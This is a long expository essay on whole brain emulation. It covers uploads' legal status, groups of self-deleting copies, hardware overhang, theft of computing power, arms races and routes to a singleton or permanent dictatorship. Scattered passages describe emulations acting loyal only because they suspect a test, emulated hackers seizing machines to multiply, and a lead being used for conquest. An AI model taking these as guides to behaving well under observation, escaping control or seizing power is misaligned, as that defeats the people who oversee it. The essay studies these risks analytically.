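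Any such agreement also has to last once humans are a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They consider this defensible, partly because a programmer has to give a new mind some set of preferences anyway. But an uploaded person already has preferences. Shulman and Bostrom also propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under that principle, it is harder to justify upholding human privileges against uploads.

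These choices may not come until well after the technology arrives. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected that within ten years of the first digital mind, there would be moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm, but only limited support for giving them full civil rights.

### Who owns a scan, and who consents to a copy

Emulations could vote or own property only if the law treated them as people. Caplan expects the law to treat them as software, at least at first, because most people would not see them as human. He argues that their creators would then choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and could enslave them. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the first scans will destroy the brain, so either the people scanned expect good treatment or somebody has killed them against their will.

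This gives the first volunteers some bargaining power, but one careless or desperate volunteer could undercut it, because copies of that person could fill many jobs. The file could also outlast the company that promised to treat it well. Hanson thought many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if researchers could more easily get legal permission to experiment on their brains. He suggested that such patients give explicit permission in advance, since they would be unable to negotiate later. A generic emulation would have no single volunteer to ask.

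Legal status also determines who inherits. An upload that counts as the same person keeps the original's house and shares, but if it counts as someone new, the heirs get them and the upload starts with nothing. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation could amount to survival, which favours letting the upload keep the property, but a second copy would have an equally good claim to it. Hanson's contract lawyer avoids the conflict by keeping everything herself.

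The lawyer therefore agrees to terms that only her copy will live under. Bostrom and Shulman argue that an AI capable of informed consent should work only if it gives that consent. But they don't think consent is enough, because an unusually compliant person could agree to endless copying, and the copies could become an enormous exploited underclass.

If every copy fully owned itself, a trained copy could sell a duplicate to a competitor, and whoever had paid $10 million for the training would lose most of the investment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting the sale of a copy's valuable skills and letting related copies share rights and responsibilities. A group of related copies might then decide together who could copy its members. Hanson also considered making every copy liable for any one copy's crimes, with insurance to spread the cost of fines. Lenders could similarly refuse to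 lend to the whole group after one member deliberately defaulted.

Enforcing any of these rules requires knowing what private computers are running. Someone who stole one copy of a mind could make millions more and enslave them on hidden machines, which is why Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a mind to kidnapping. They propose a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report any crimes, and then erase its memory of everything else.

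## Groups of copies that act as one

Laws on copying, voting and property treat an emulation as someone who wants to keep running and keep what it earns. In his 2010 paper, Shulman describes groups of copies, which he calls superorganisms, that might not insist on either. Their members are related emulations, each willing to be deleted if that serves aims they all share. Shulman argues that superorganisms would produce more than other emulations and that their members could trust one another without courts. These advantages might let them replace nearly everyone else in a market where wages barely cover the cost of running an emulation. Hanson accepts much of the productivity argument but doubts that it leads to large groups.

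### What a group gains by deleting its members

People get tired, bored and distracted, and they do no work while asleep. To avoid this, a group of emulations could save its members regularly, find the saved state that works best, and start a fresh copy from it for each short job. When the copy finished, the group would delete it and give the hardware to the next one. For a longer job, one copy would first learn what the work required. The group would then save that copy and split the rest of the job into short tasks for new copies made from that saved state.

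Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose an ordinary emulation works 12 of every 24 hours, as Hanson expects, and its best state is 1.5 times as productive as its average one. Copies restarted from the best state could work all 24 hours, so the same hardware would produce

(24 × 1.5) ÷ (12 × 1) = 3 times as much.

If copies ran at human speed and each did a one-hour job, each set of hardware would run 8,760 copies a year. A copy that insisted on running longer would take that time from a fresher one, so the gain disappears if copies refuse to stop.

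A group could soften this by archiving copies instead of deleting them. Storing a year's worth of full copies, at 2 petabytes each, would take about 17.5 exabytes, nearly as much as the compressed images of a whole human brain. Storing only the changes since the last snapshot would take less space, and Hanson expects emulations in a mature economy to be able to afford an archive copy every five minutes of experience. But archiving does little for a copy that wants to go on living if nobody will ever run the file.

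Restarting copies raises output only once. Shulman expects more from experiments, because their results accumulate. A group could teach the same skill to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best performers as the template for the next round. It could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and the group would delete the failures to free their hardware. If each round raised productivity by 3%, about 24 rounds would double it.

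Larger experiments would bring diminishing returns. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million about 4.9, so using a thousand times as many copies increases the best copy's lead over the average by only about half. Some of that lead would be luck, which the next generation would not inherit. Early experiments would also be expensive. Running 1,000 copies for a month would cost $29 billion at $40,000 an hour per copy, compared with $14 million at $20 an hour.

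A training method that works on one mind may not work on another. Shulman notes that the more a method depends on one person's quirks, the more the group of copies descended from that person benefits from discovering it.

The same methods could produce copies that the group trusts. All copies of a saved state start with the same motives, so testers could study that state exhaustively by putting copies through staged situations and observing their software directly. A copy's values might still change with experience, which Shulman calls value divergence and others call value drift. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before their values changed much, and fresh copies would replace them.

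Even extensive testing leaves some doubt. If 1,000 randomly chosen situations produce no betrayal, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A situation that turned one copy against the group would probably turn all identical copies against it. Emulations might also behave well because they suspected a test. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so that anyone in an unusual situation would suspect a simulation and act loyally. This loyalty would be useful to an employer, but it would not mean that the emulations shared the employer's values.

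Deleting copies also limits how much experience they can gain. A copy that spends five years learning tax law may change its mind about the group in that time. The group can save the trained lawyer and make short-lived copies from that file, but it has to test the lawyer's loyalty again.

### Why anyone would accept deletion

Shulman's argument depends on people whose copies will agree to stop, and he looks for them among those who share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of survival. Parfit thought that what matters is whether you and a future person are linked by what he called Relation R, not whether you are strictly the same person. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and overlapping chains of these connections.

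A group might save an emulated accountant at 9 a.m., run a copy until 10, delete it and start another from the 9 a.m. file. The second copy has all the first one's memories and plans except those from that hour. Someone who cares about psychological similarity could see the deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking, a comparison Shulman takes from Hanson's 1994 essay. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that when a short-lived copy ends, emulations will see it as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

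In a 2009 survey, philosophers were divided on whether a person survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death. Shulman points out that the question concerned only survival through a successor. The accountant deleted at 10 has no successor who remembers the last hour, only a sibling who never lived it, so accepting deletion requires a broader view of survival than the one in the survey.

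People with a narrower view of identity might still accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her commitments. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences might agree to be deleted and replaced by a copy that would do more good. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine such values with high productivity. The group could strengthen their motivation through the same experiments it used for training.

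He also argues that a self-interested founder would want her copies to care about each other. Suppose A cares only about her future selves and creates copies B and C. If she cares about both equally, she will want them to value each other as much as themselves, because otherwise they may harm each other over things that make no difference to her. So she would try to make them less selfish than she is.

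It is easier to find people who will agree to be copied than copies who will agree to stop running. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, suggests recruiting egoists who don't identify with their copies and so don't mind what happens to them. But each copy would be an egoist too, and would object strongly to its own deletion. Hanson argued in 1994 that selection would favour uploads who valued life even when it was hard or short. Such uploads would readily create a copy with an hour to live, though that copy might want to live longer.

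### How a modest advantage could displace everyone else

Suppose an hour of emulated work costs $20 to run, and competition has pushed the price of that work down to $20. A superorganism that gets 10% more done per hour can supply the same work for

$20 ÷ 1.1 = $18.18.

A superorganism can charge $19.50 an hour and make a profit of $1.32, while a self-concerned emulation loses 50 cents an hour at that price. If other superorganisms appear and push the price down to $18.18, she loses $1.82 an hour, and $5,000 of savings will last less than four months. Running more slowly does not help, because her earnings fall along with her costs.

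Shulman concludes that superorganisms could become most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. His argument applies to emulations that depend on wages. An emulation who owned her hardware could keep working and accept a lower income than she would get by renting the hardware out. Governments could also protect self-concerned workers, though Shulman doubts that one country could do so for long while others did not.

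The profit of $1.32 lasts only while the superorganism limits its numbers. An improved emulation that copied itself without restraint would soon drive the price of its labour down to its running cost, and nobody would recover the cost of the experiments. Software companies solve this problem with copyright, but labour is a much larger share of business costs than software, so businesses would be far more tempted to pirate an improved worker. Members who shared the group's aims would refuse to make unauthorised copies, so a superorganism could limit copying without needing a court to enforce a licence.

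### Hanson's reply

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of these gains. Before making a copy, an emulation would agree to the terms of the copy's life, including its starting resources and that the copy would end when it could no longer pay to run. Farmers have long lived with the risk of starving if their land did not produce enough, without having to be devoted to a common cause. Hanson thinks such deals would require some selection for people who accept them peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would.

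This is a good answer to the argument from productivity. In Hanson's own scenario, temporary copies do most of the work, so he and Shulman agree that copies would be deleted on a vast scale but disagree about the motive. Emulations could even agree to the experiments by contract. The commenter in *Superintelligence 18* who suggests recruiting egoists also predicts that emulations facing starvation would consent to extensive changes to their minds in return for little more than a promise not to be left in abject pain.

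Contracts are weaker at the end of a copy's life. Whoever controls the hardware can switch the copy off, but a copy with ten minutes left has no future wages to lose, so it could do careless work or leak a secret. It might still behave well to protect its lineage's reputation. Hanson expects emulations to trust their lineages more than people trust their families, and lineages to share finances and liability. But a copy that accepts its own end and still protects its lineage's reputation is already acting much like a member of a superorganism.

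Contracts also need someone to enforce them, and Shulman's case for shared values is strongest where nobody can. Hanson replies that emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Extending those rights to disputes within a lineage would then take little extra effort. Hanson's solution works if the authorities can find out what private computers are running. Otherwise, a group whose members don't steal from one another keeps a real advantage.

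Hanson's other objections mostly concern size. He argues that one central emulation that sends out only short-lived copies will adapt poorly to varied work. A copy that spends years as a surgeon changes differently from one that spends them as a lawyer, and there may be no easy way to merge the two. The best single template for all jobs may be worse at each than the best specialist. Shulman's scheme already allows some specialisation, since the group takes new snapshots after training. A lineage could keep one template for surgery and another for law, but it would have to test each for loyalty and settle disputes between them. Hanson partly concedes this in a note added to his post. He writes that all the workers doing a given range of tasks may be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that they will find it somewhat easier to agree on values. He sees no reason for this to extend to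 much larger groups.

Hanson also suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that can be copied into every part of a large system with almost no effort. Values may instead be tangled up with everything else in a mind, so that parts adapting to different conditions develop different values, and the differences are hard to find and correct. He points out that organisms and firms have always shared values more at small scales than at large ones, more within a brain than a species and more within a team than a nation. This is only moderately good evidence about emulations, because no family or firm has ever been able to restore its members to a tested earlier state. But restoring them also erases what they have learned, so it doesn't remove the difficulty Hanson describes.

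Dai (2019) argues the opposite for AI in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Human firms stop growing partly because the work of coordinating employees grows faster than their number. Ten people form 45 pairs, for example, while 1,000 form 499,500. Dai expects AGI to loosen this limit. Emulations copied from one template would also avoid some of this work, since each would have a good idea of what the others wanted, but they would still have to tell each other what they had found out. Hanson observes that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

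He adds that evolution has already shaped humans to fit into loyal teams, so making minds even more loyal to their teams would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. That is plausible but untested. Shulman's argument depends only on loyalty to near-identical copies of oneself, which evolution has had little chance to optimise, since even identical twins lead separate lives.

Emulations outside a lineage might act to keep it small. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that industrial economies had to weaken strong clans, which cooperated well internally but favoured relatives and discouraged people from moving or changing jobs. He expects the firms and cities of emulations to watch for the same favouritism and avoid relying on any one lineage. They would have an incentive to do so, but a firm would also have an incentive to rely on a lineage that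 was 10% cheaper than other suppliers.

So contracts could replace shared values for much ordinary work, and the problems of specialisation and scale make it unlikely that one lineage would run a whole civilisation. There could still be thousands of superorganisms, each with its own trade. The robot-like workers Caplan described on Econlib would be devoted to an employer instead of a lineage, and a company that held their scans could get many of the same benefits for its shareholders.

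### Selection against consciousness and enjoyment

Superorganisms would still consist of recognisable human minds, but Bostrom worried in 2004 that selection among uploads might eventually remove these too. In one of his scenarios, "The Mindless Outsourcers", researchers first learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, which he calls modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread, and some modules specialise in translating between standards.

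Uploads then start renting modules to do what they used to do themselves. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to express its thoughts. Eventually it hires an executive module that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to more efficient rivals. The surviving complexes might be smaller than a human mind, or they might be vast colonies of modules. Bostrom notes that people don't usually regard a corporation or a piece of computer code as conscious. If none of the new complexes were conscious either, society would be rich and technically advanced but contain nobody whose welfare mattered.

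Nobody knows which modules, if any, an upload would have to keep in order to stay conscious. People have outsourced arithmetic to calculators for decades without becoming less conscious. Bostrom also admits that standardising modules might be almost unworkable, because a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive. In that case, the most efficient package could be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange signals at high bandwidth.

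Hanson thinks brains are too complex and poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them much during the era he describes. He expects emulations to keep all the major human capacities, though some may be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. If he is right, the outsourcers are a distant problem. But his forecast is a mild version of Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which workers stay conscious but spend their lives doing repetitive work because friendship, humour and play no longer help anyone compete.

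It is unclear whether such workers would be miserable. The notes in *Superintelligence 18* list reasons to doubt that they would be, including that employers would select people who like work and that emulations need not suffer injury. Happiness might also make people work harder, in which case selection would preserve it.

Play might also survive because dancing, joking and writing poetry can show off health, intelligence or wealth in ways that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve play. Much display in nature helps animals attract mates, which uploads don't need to reproduce, and an auditor could verify an upload's abilities directly with fewer resources. Even if uploads still showed off, they might do it through something like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own wealth to outdo their rivals.

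*Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) predicts a similar combination of specialisation and unity. Few future agents would have humans' general abilities, and most would be specialists within larger wholes, somewhat like cells in a body. The forecast assumes that no singleton or small group of agents has already absorbed everyone else.

Minds that enjoy life might die out as competitors took their resources, or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

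Preventing the wrong kinds of mind from appearing would not be enough. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfect, but uploads would still change as they learned and combined modules in new ways. Some people alive now would also choose to copy themselves freely and give up leisure, and their copies would spread even if nobody else ever changed. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" in which an upload that wants to modify itself first makes a copy, which can reverse the change if the copy disapproves of the result. This could slow change in individuals who wanted to stay as they were.

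He prefers to change what pays, by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life. If outsourcing makes an upload g times more productive, a tax that removes its whole advantage takes the share

t = 1 − 1/g.

An upload that produces 10% more (g = 1.1) would need a tax of 9%, and one that produces ten times as much would need a tax of 90%. Subsidies would reduce the tax required. But a country that imposed the tax would fall behind countries that didn't, which is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could sustain such a policy.

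### Joining minds directly

*Coalescing Minds* (2012), by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, explores a closer union, in which artificial connections link two or more brains. The effects could range from better communication to merging the minds into one, the reverse of the split-brain operation in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum to control epilepsy.

The proposed route is an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that works as closely with the brain as the brain's own areas work with each other. Sotala and Valpola argue that the whole cortex processes information in much the same way, and that its areas can learn to exchange signals. If so, engineers could build artificial cortex to one general design and let the brain learn to use it. Two people could then connect their exocortices, and might share particular memories without merging permanently. A person's mind might also gradually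 move onto the exocortex as the biological brain aged, turning a hybrid into an upload.

Wiring is as big an obstacle to linking living people's brains as it is to replacing half a brain, because a link as rich as the corpus callosum would need hundreds of millions of electrodes. Two emulations, however, could exchange the same signals over an ordinary data-centre cable.

Each brain would also have to learn to interpret the other's signals. The two halves of a brain develop together, but two adults have spent decades developing their own patterns of activity for the same words and faces. Nobody knows how long the learning would take or how much it would change either person. The merged mind might also inherit two sets of motives and have no settled way to choose between them.

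Recent copies of one person would avoid much of this, because their patterns would still be nearly identical. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Combining what two copies had learned would be harder. The crudest method would start from the synaptic strengths w₀ that they shared before splitting, and add the changes that each had made since:

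w = w₀ + Δw_A + Δw_B.

This might work if the surgeon's training and the lawyer's training had altered different synapses. If both had altered the same synapses, the sum could damage both skills. The formula also does not cover connections that had grown or disappeared. An hour of separate experience would be easier to combine than ten years. If copies could merge after a short job, the group would keep what each one learned, and a member would no longer have to accept losing the last hour of its life.

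## Computer security, war and the balance between states

A superorganism would threaten its rivals most if it could grow before they could respond. The number of copies a group could start in its first week depends on how much computing power exists when researchers solve the last missing step.

### Hardware overhang

If computing power is the last obstacle to emulation, there will be few emulations at first, and researchers can add more only as chips get cheaper. If scanning or modelling is the last obstacle, there will already be enough computing power to run many emulations from the start, a situation called a hardware overhang.

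Suppose a project can spend $350 million a year on computing, the central estimate of what one early emulation would cost, and that this cost halves every two years. The table shows how many emulations the project could run.

| Years since it could first afford one | Computing solved last | Modelling solved last, in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Both columns end at 1,024 emulations, but in one case governments have had 20 years to get used to them, while in the other a thousand appear on the same day. Worldwide, the stock of AI hardware forecast for the end of 2026 would have room for about 2,000 emulations. If that stock doubled every two years and the first working model appeared in 2048, there would be room for about 4 million.

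Sandberg's Monte Carlo model, described earlier, shows a similar contrast. In runs where hardware was the last technology to be ready, a million dollars bought between 0.001 and 1 emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the largest cluster of runs had fewer than 1,000 emulations per million dollars. The most extreme results came from runs in which the brain was unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough came late.

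Sandberg and Shulman made the same argument about AI in a talk that Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They suspected that AI depended on rare insights, which extra staff could not speed up much, so ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't do what a thousand could do in ten. If the insights came late, hardware would be plentiful and the change would be sudden. Few people would have prepared for it, because people have little incentive to maintain costly protections against something that seems unlikely.

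Sandberg suggested working harder on brain scanning and the related neuroscience, so that emulation might arrive while computing power was still the limit. He warned that if researchers got stuck on the neuroscience, emulation would have an overhang of its own. They do seem to be stuck, because a few companies could already afford the chips for one emulation but nobody has a model to run on them. Each year of delay adds to the overhang.

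### Why an earlier date might be safer

Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked for features of the technology that could make it catastrophic and policies that could make it safer. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens. Broadly, they thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If a parliament takes a year to pass a law, emulations running at five times human speed would have the equivalent of five years to think, and those running at the thousand times human speed Hanson expects would have a thousand years.

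They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If the model is ready before the scanners, a company may have to copy its whole workforce from one or two people's scans. If laboratories have scanned hundreds of people by the time the model works, all of them can be emulated at once, which makes it harder for one lineage to get far ahead.

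The two suggestions can conflict. Scanning many people first leaves modelling until last, which lets an overhang build up. Scanning 100 brains would also cost $400 billion, even at the low estimate of $4 billion each. Chips are already ahead of the neuroscience, so working on modelling is the surest way to bring the date forward, but success would leave less time to collect a varied set of scans.

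### What happens if attackers can steal computing power

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger also depended on whether owners could enforce property rights in computer processing time ("CPU cycles"). Emulation looks comparatively safe if they can, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing time is easy to steal.

Eckersley gave part of the reason in an interview summarised in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). Today a billionaire who wants a large organisation has to find people and manage them well. An emulation could turn 1,000 times the resources into 1,000 times the capacity by filling the new hardware with copies that share its goals. An emulated hacker that stole computers could therefore use them to run more copies of itself.

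Suppose each emulated hacker captures enough hardware in a month to run a more copies, and owners win back a share d of the stolen hardware in the same month. The number of hackers N then changes as

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + a − d).

If a is 0.5 and d is 0.4, 100 hackers become 1,000 in about two years. If a is 0.4 and d is 0.5, 100 hackers fall to 10 in slightly less time. A fairly small change in the balance between attack and defence can therefore determine whether the hackers spread or die out.

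One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". If defence never worked, d in the formula would be zero, and the hackers would spread until they ran out of computers to capture. A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a science-fiction forum thread, adds that if very capable AI arrived first, it would probably find emulations easy to hack or enslave. Most forecasters expect AI to arrive first, so emulations may need protection from attackers more capable than any human.

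Weak security also gives each side a reason to strike early. Eckersley worried that groups of emulations who feared one another might attack first, and that the attacks might escalate unpredictably. ORF (2026), an Indian think tank, adds that emulations in military systems could make decisions faster than humans and make it harder to tell who was responsible. A government that has minutes to respond and can't identify its attacker may well retaliate against the wrong country.

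Early emulations would be difficult to run on stolen hardware. Each would need about 20,000 chips on one site, and the owner would notice losing $40,000 worth of computing an hour. A distilled emulation on 15 chips could run unnoticed in almost any data centre. The security problem would therefore get worse as emulations got cheaper, and might peak years after the first emulation.

### The conditional case for open research

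Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether operators can keep the computers secure. If they can, publishing the methods and code should make emulation safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing them may make it more dangerous. One possible reason is that publication lets many groups start at about the same time, so nobody has a long lead, but also gives a thief everything except the hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg found some arguments that security is achievable, and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software.

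*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* argues that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain's abilities long before they can reproduce a person, and that AI developers will use whatever works. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and only complete success helps. A secret project might keep partial results from AI developers, but the essay considers it implausible that a project of that size could prevent leaks. It makes a partial exception for connectomics, which records the brain's wiring without explaining how the brain learns.

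How much emulation research would speed up AGI is disputed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. That makes the objection look weak at current funding, although a project close to success would reveal much more than today's research does.

### How looser rules could give one country a decisive lead

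Even with secure computers, countries would compete over what they allowed. Shulman expects a country that permits superorganisms to grow faster than one that bans them. Suppose the permissive country's economy doubles every T months, and its rival's rules stretch the rival's doubling time to 1.25T. If they start out equal, the ratio of their outputs after t months is

2^(t/T − t/(1.25T)) = 2^(0.2t/T).

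The ratio reaches ten after about 16.6 doubling times. In Hanson's growth model, where the economy doubles every 18 months, that takes 25 years. If the economy doubles every month, it takes 17 months.

The pressure to deregulate therefore depends heavily on how fast growth is. Shulman assumed doubling times of perhaps weeks, and at that pace a country might fall behind before its legislature had finished debating the rules. He thought that other countries might then abandon their restrictions, or that the permissive country would spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary. At 18 months per doubling, the permissive country would be only two and a half times as large after ten years, so its rival would have time to negotiate.

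A larger economy is not enough to overcome a nuclear arsenal. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), writing about AI, point out that a country slightly behind in military technology can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They think the leading country could safely disarm nuclear rivals only if it were many technological generations ahead. A lead of a few months could be that large if it came just as research sped up enormously.

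The nuclear race shows that leads of several years are possible. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project and Britain had formally taken part in it. Emulations running at five times human speed would have 20 years to think during a four-year lead, and two and a half years during a six-month lead. They could still build and test the weapons they designed only as fast as ordinary factories allowed.

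Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead, because news of a success would attract enormous investment and technical information would leak. He thought one country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but saw no way for it to take over completely without a powerful cartel or world government. Shulman answered that copying one loyal person is an easy way to build a cartel.

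In a follow-up post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman described how a lead could grow. Let s be the research done so far on improving emulations, measured in researcher-years, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s).

Better emulation software allows the same hardware to run more emulated researchers, who can then improve the software further. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at a steady rate. If it rises more slowly, progress gradually slows, and if it rises faster, progress accelerates until something else limits it. More hardware speeds up every step, so a large hardware overhang would help whoever controlled it.

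Hanson replied that Shulman had made an economic mistake, because profits from selling emulations don't make a company better at improving them, and anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that only the leader could spend its money on cheap emulated researchers, while everyone else still had to hire people. This is right once an emulated researcher costs less than a human one, but until then the leader would do better to hire people too. Even afterwards, the advantage would be small if rivals could already buy cheaper research from AI.

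### Who has the chips

Shulman expected a government to take over any company that was about to release cheap emulations. He very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the consequences would leave the company in private hands. The government could then give the project a large share of the country's data centres, which he thought could run many millions of copies immediately.

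Today's hardware falls far short of that. The first 100,000 H100s in xAI's Colossus cluster could run five emulations. A government that controlled a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2026 could run 200, for a total of $8 million an hour. It could hire far more human scientists for the same money. In the 2048 example above, a tenth of the stock would run about 400,000 emulations, and a research workforce of that size could give its owner a real lead.

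The United States is best placed to try, because American companies own most of the largest AI clusters. But those companies depend on chips from abroad. The memo's hardware forecast draws on the production capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war over Taiwan could cut off new supplies to everyone. That would favour the country with the largest existing stock of chips, but no country could expand its population of emulations quickly.

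### Two nuclear powers

Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two countries with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would therefore face a 90% chance of death if they attacked. A superorganism would replace its lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war, and its members would regard the losses as no worse than everyday deletions.

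The example assumes that hardware is easy to replace. Growing back from 10% to full strength takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). That is just over three months if the economy doubles monthly, but five years if it doubles every 18 months. A strike that completely destroyed the other country would also destroy its computers, leaving mainly land, minerals and energy to capture. A country that imported its chips could not be sure of buying more after starting a nuclear war.

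Emulations would also be a concentrated target. Each early one would need thousands of chips at a single site, and Hanson expects the later economy to concentrate in a few dense cities. A retaliatory strike on those sites might destroy nearly every copy instead of 90%. Even if it destroyed only 90%, the victor could be vulnerable to a third country. If all three countries had begun with equal strength, the victor would have a tenth of the third country's strength until it rebuilt.

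Backups narrow the difference between the two populations. A self-concerned emulation with a recent copy in a remote bunker might not regard the destruction of its computer as death if it trusted someone to restore it. But backing up individuals takes far more storage. At 2 petabytes each, backups of a million different people would need 2 zettabytes, an eighth of the world's storage in 2025. A superorganism that ran a million workers from 1,000 templates could back up the templates in a thousandth of that space, and could keep spare copies in many places.

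The superorganism's aims matter most. Suppose each country controls half the world's resources, and the superorganism cares only about how much it will control in the long run. If it attacks, there is a probability q that retaliation will wipe it out, templates included. Otherwise it eventually controls everything. Attacking gives it a better expected result whenever

1 − q > ½,

so it would accept almost a 50% risk of total destruction. Few people would support a war on those terms.

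But the definition of a superorganism does not require such aims. A lineage might be willing to die for a constitution or for the biological humans in its country, and no backup could restore those humans after a nuclear strike. A rival facing a more ruthless lineage could target things the lineage could not easily replace, such as chip factories and the archives that held its templates.

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson objected to this way of thinking. He argued that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas countries would adopt emulation for the same reason they adopt any technology that cuts costs. He warned that if everyone assumes everyone else is preparing for total war, total war will follow. Shulman replied that trade and taxes give governments a selfish reason to leave other people alive, and that this reason disappears once those people's work is worth less than the cost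 of supporting them. He wanted treaties backed by inspection, because the alternative was to trust whoever was ahead.

### Inspectors who are copies

Treaties on software are hard to verify. As Shulman and Armstrong note, a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. A country that broke a treaty in secret might also become too strong to punish. Early emulations would be easier to find than most software, because 20,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts before cooling. An emulation that needed only fifteen H100s would be harder to find, because it would draw about as much power as four electric kettles.

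Shulman proposes using copies as inspectors. Suppose copies of one lineage run one country's government and copies of another run its rival's. Both lineages contribute members to joint teams that work inside both countries. Open-source software hosts each team and protects it from tampering. All the members see the same sensor feeds, and each member has an independent way to alert the outside world. They may send only short, public messages, which leaves little room for coded ones. The teams also return regularly to an earlier saved state, so they forget what they have seen. Each country can then let foreign inspectors into its most sensitive sites without worrying that they will use the information to attack it.

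An inspector might need as much hardware as the emulation it watched, so watching every emulation all the time could take half of all the hardware. Random checks would be cheaper. If a team checked a site in 1% of hours, chosen at random, its chance of catching a violation that lasted a week would be

1 − 0.99^168 ≈ 82%.

For a violation lasting 30 days, it would be over 99.9%. This assumes that the inspectors recognise any violation they see, which may be difficult if they have forgotten everything suspicious from earlier visits.

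A bigger problem is that the host country controls the building, the power and the cables, so it could trap the team in a convincing simulation. Open-source code helps only if both countries can confirm that the machine is running it. The scheme therefore needs secure computers, as does Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness.

### Routes to a singleton, and to permanent tyranny

If enough lineages joined such a treaty, their inspectors could enforce one set of rules everywhere, which would amount to a singleton. Shulman thinks emulations would want this because unrestrained competition would push them into dangerous experiments. A lineage might have to alter its members' minds, even at the risk of insanity, or fall below subsistence. Competition could also continue in space, where rival colonists might use almost all the resources they found to travel faster and leave little for lives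 worth living.

In his 2008 comments, Shulman described conquest as another route. A national project would scan only skilled and loyal people, test their copies exhaustively and put them in charge of military robots. The country would then be safe from rebellion, and its nuclear weapons would deter foreign attack. Its copies would do billions of person-years of research and extend their control to the rest of the planet. Hanson doubted that early copies would be so united, since twins fight and ideological movements split into factions. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that countries with a decisive lead in AI could use it to enforce safety rules and slow down later steps, which would require less conquest but a lot of trust.

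The methods that would keep a treaty stable could also keep a dictatorship in power. Dictators today rely on soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders, change their minds or fight over the succession. Shulman points out that a state could fill all these jobs with billions of copies of one tested mind, and replace each copy before its views changed. There might be enough copies to assign one to each of the other residents. At $20 an hour, watching one person around the clock would cost about $175,000 a year, so surveillance on that scale would need much cheaper emulations. Controlling an army or a secret police force would take far fewer copies.

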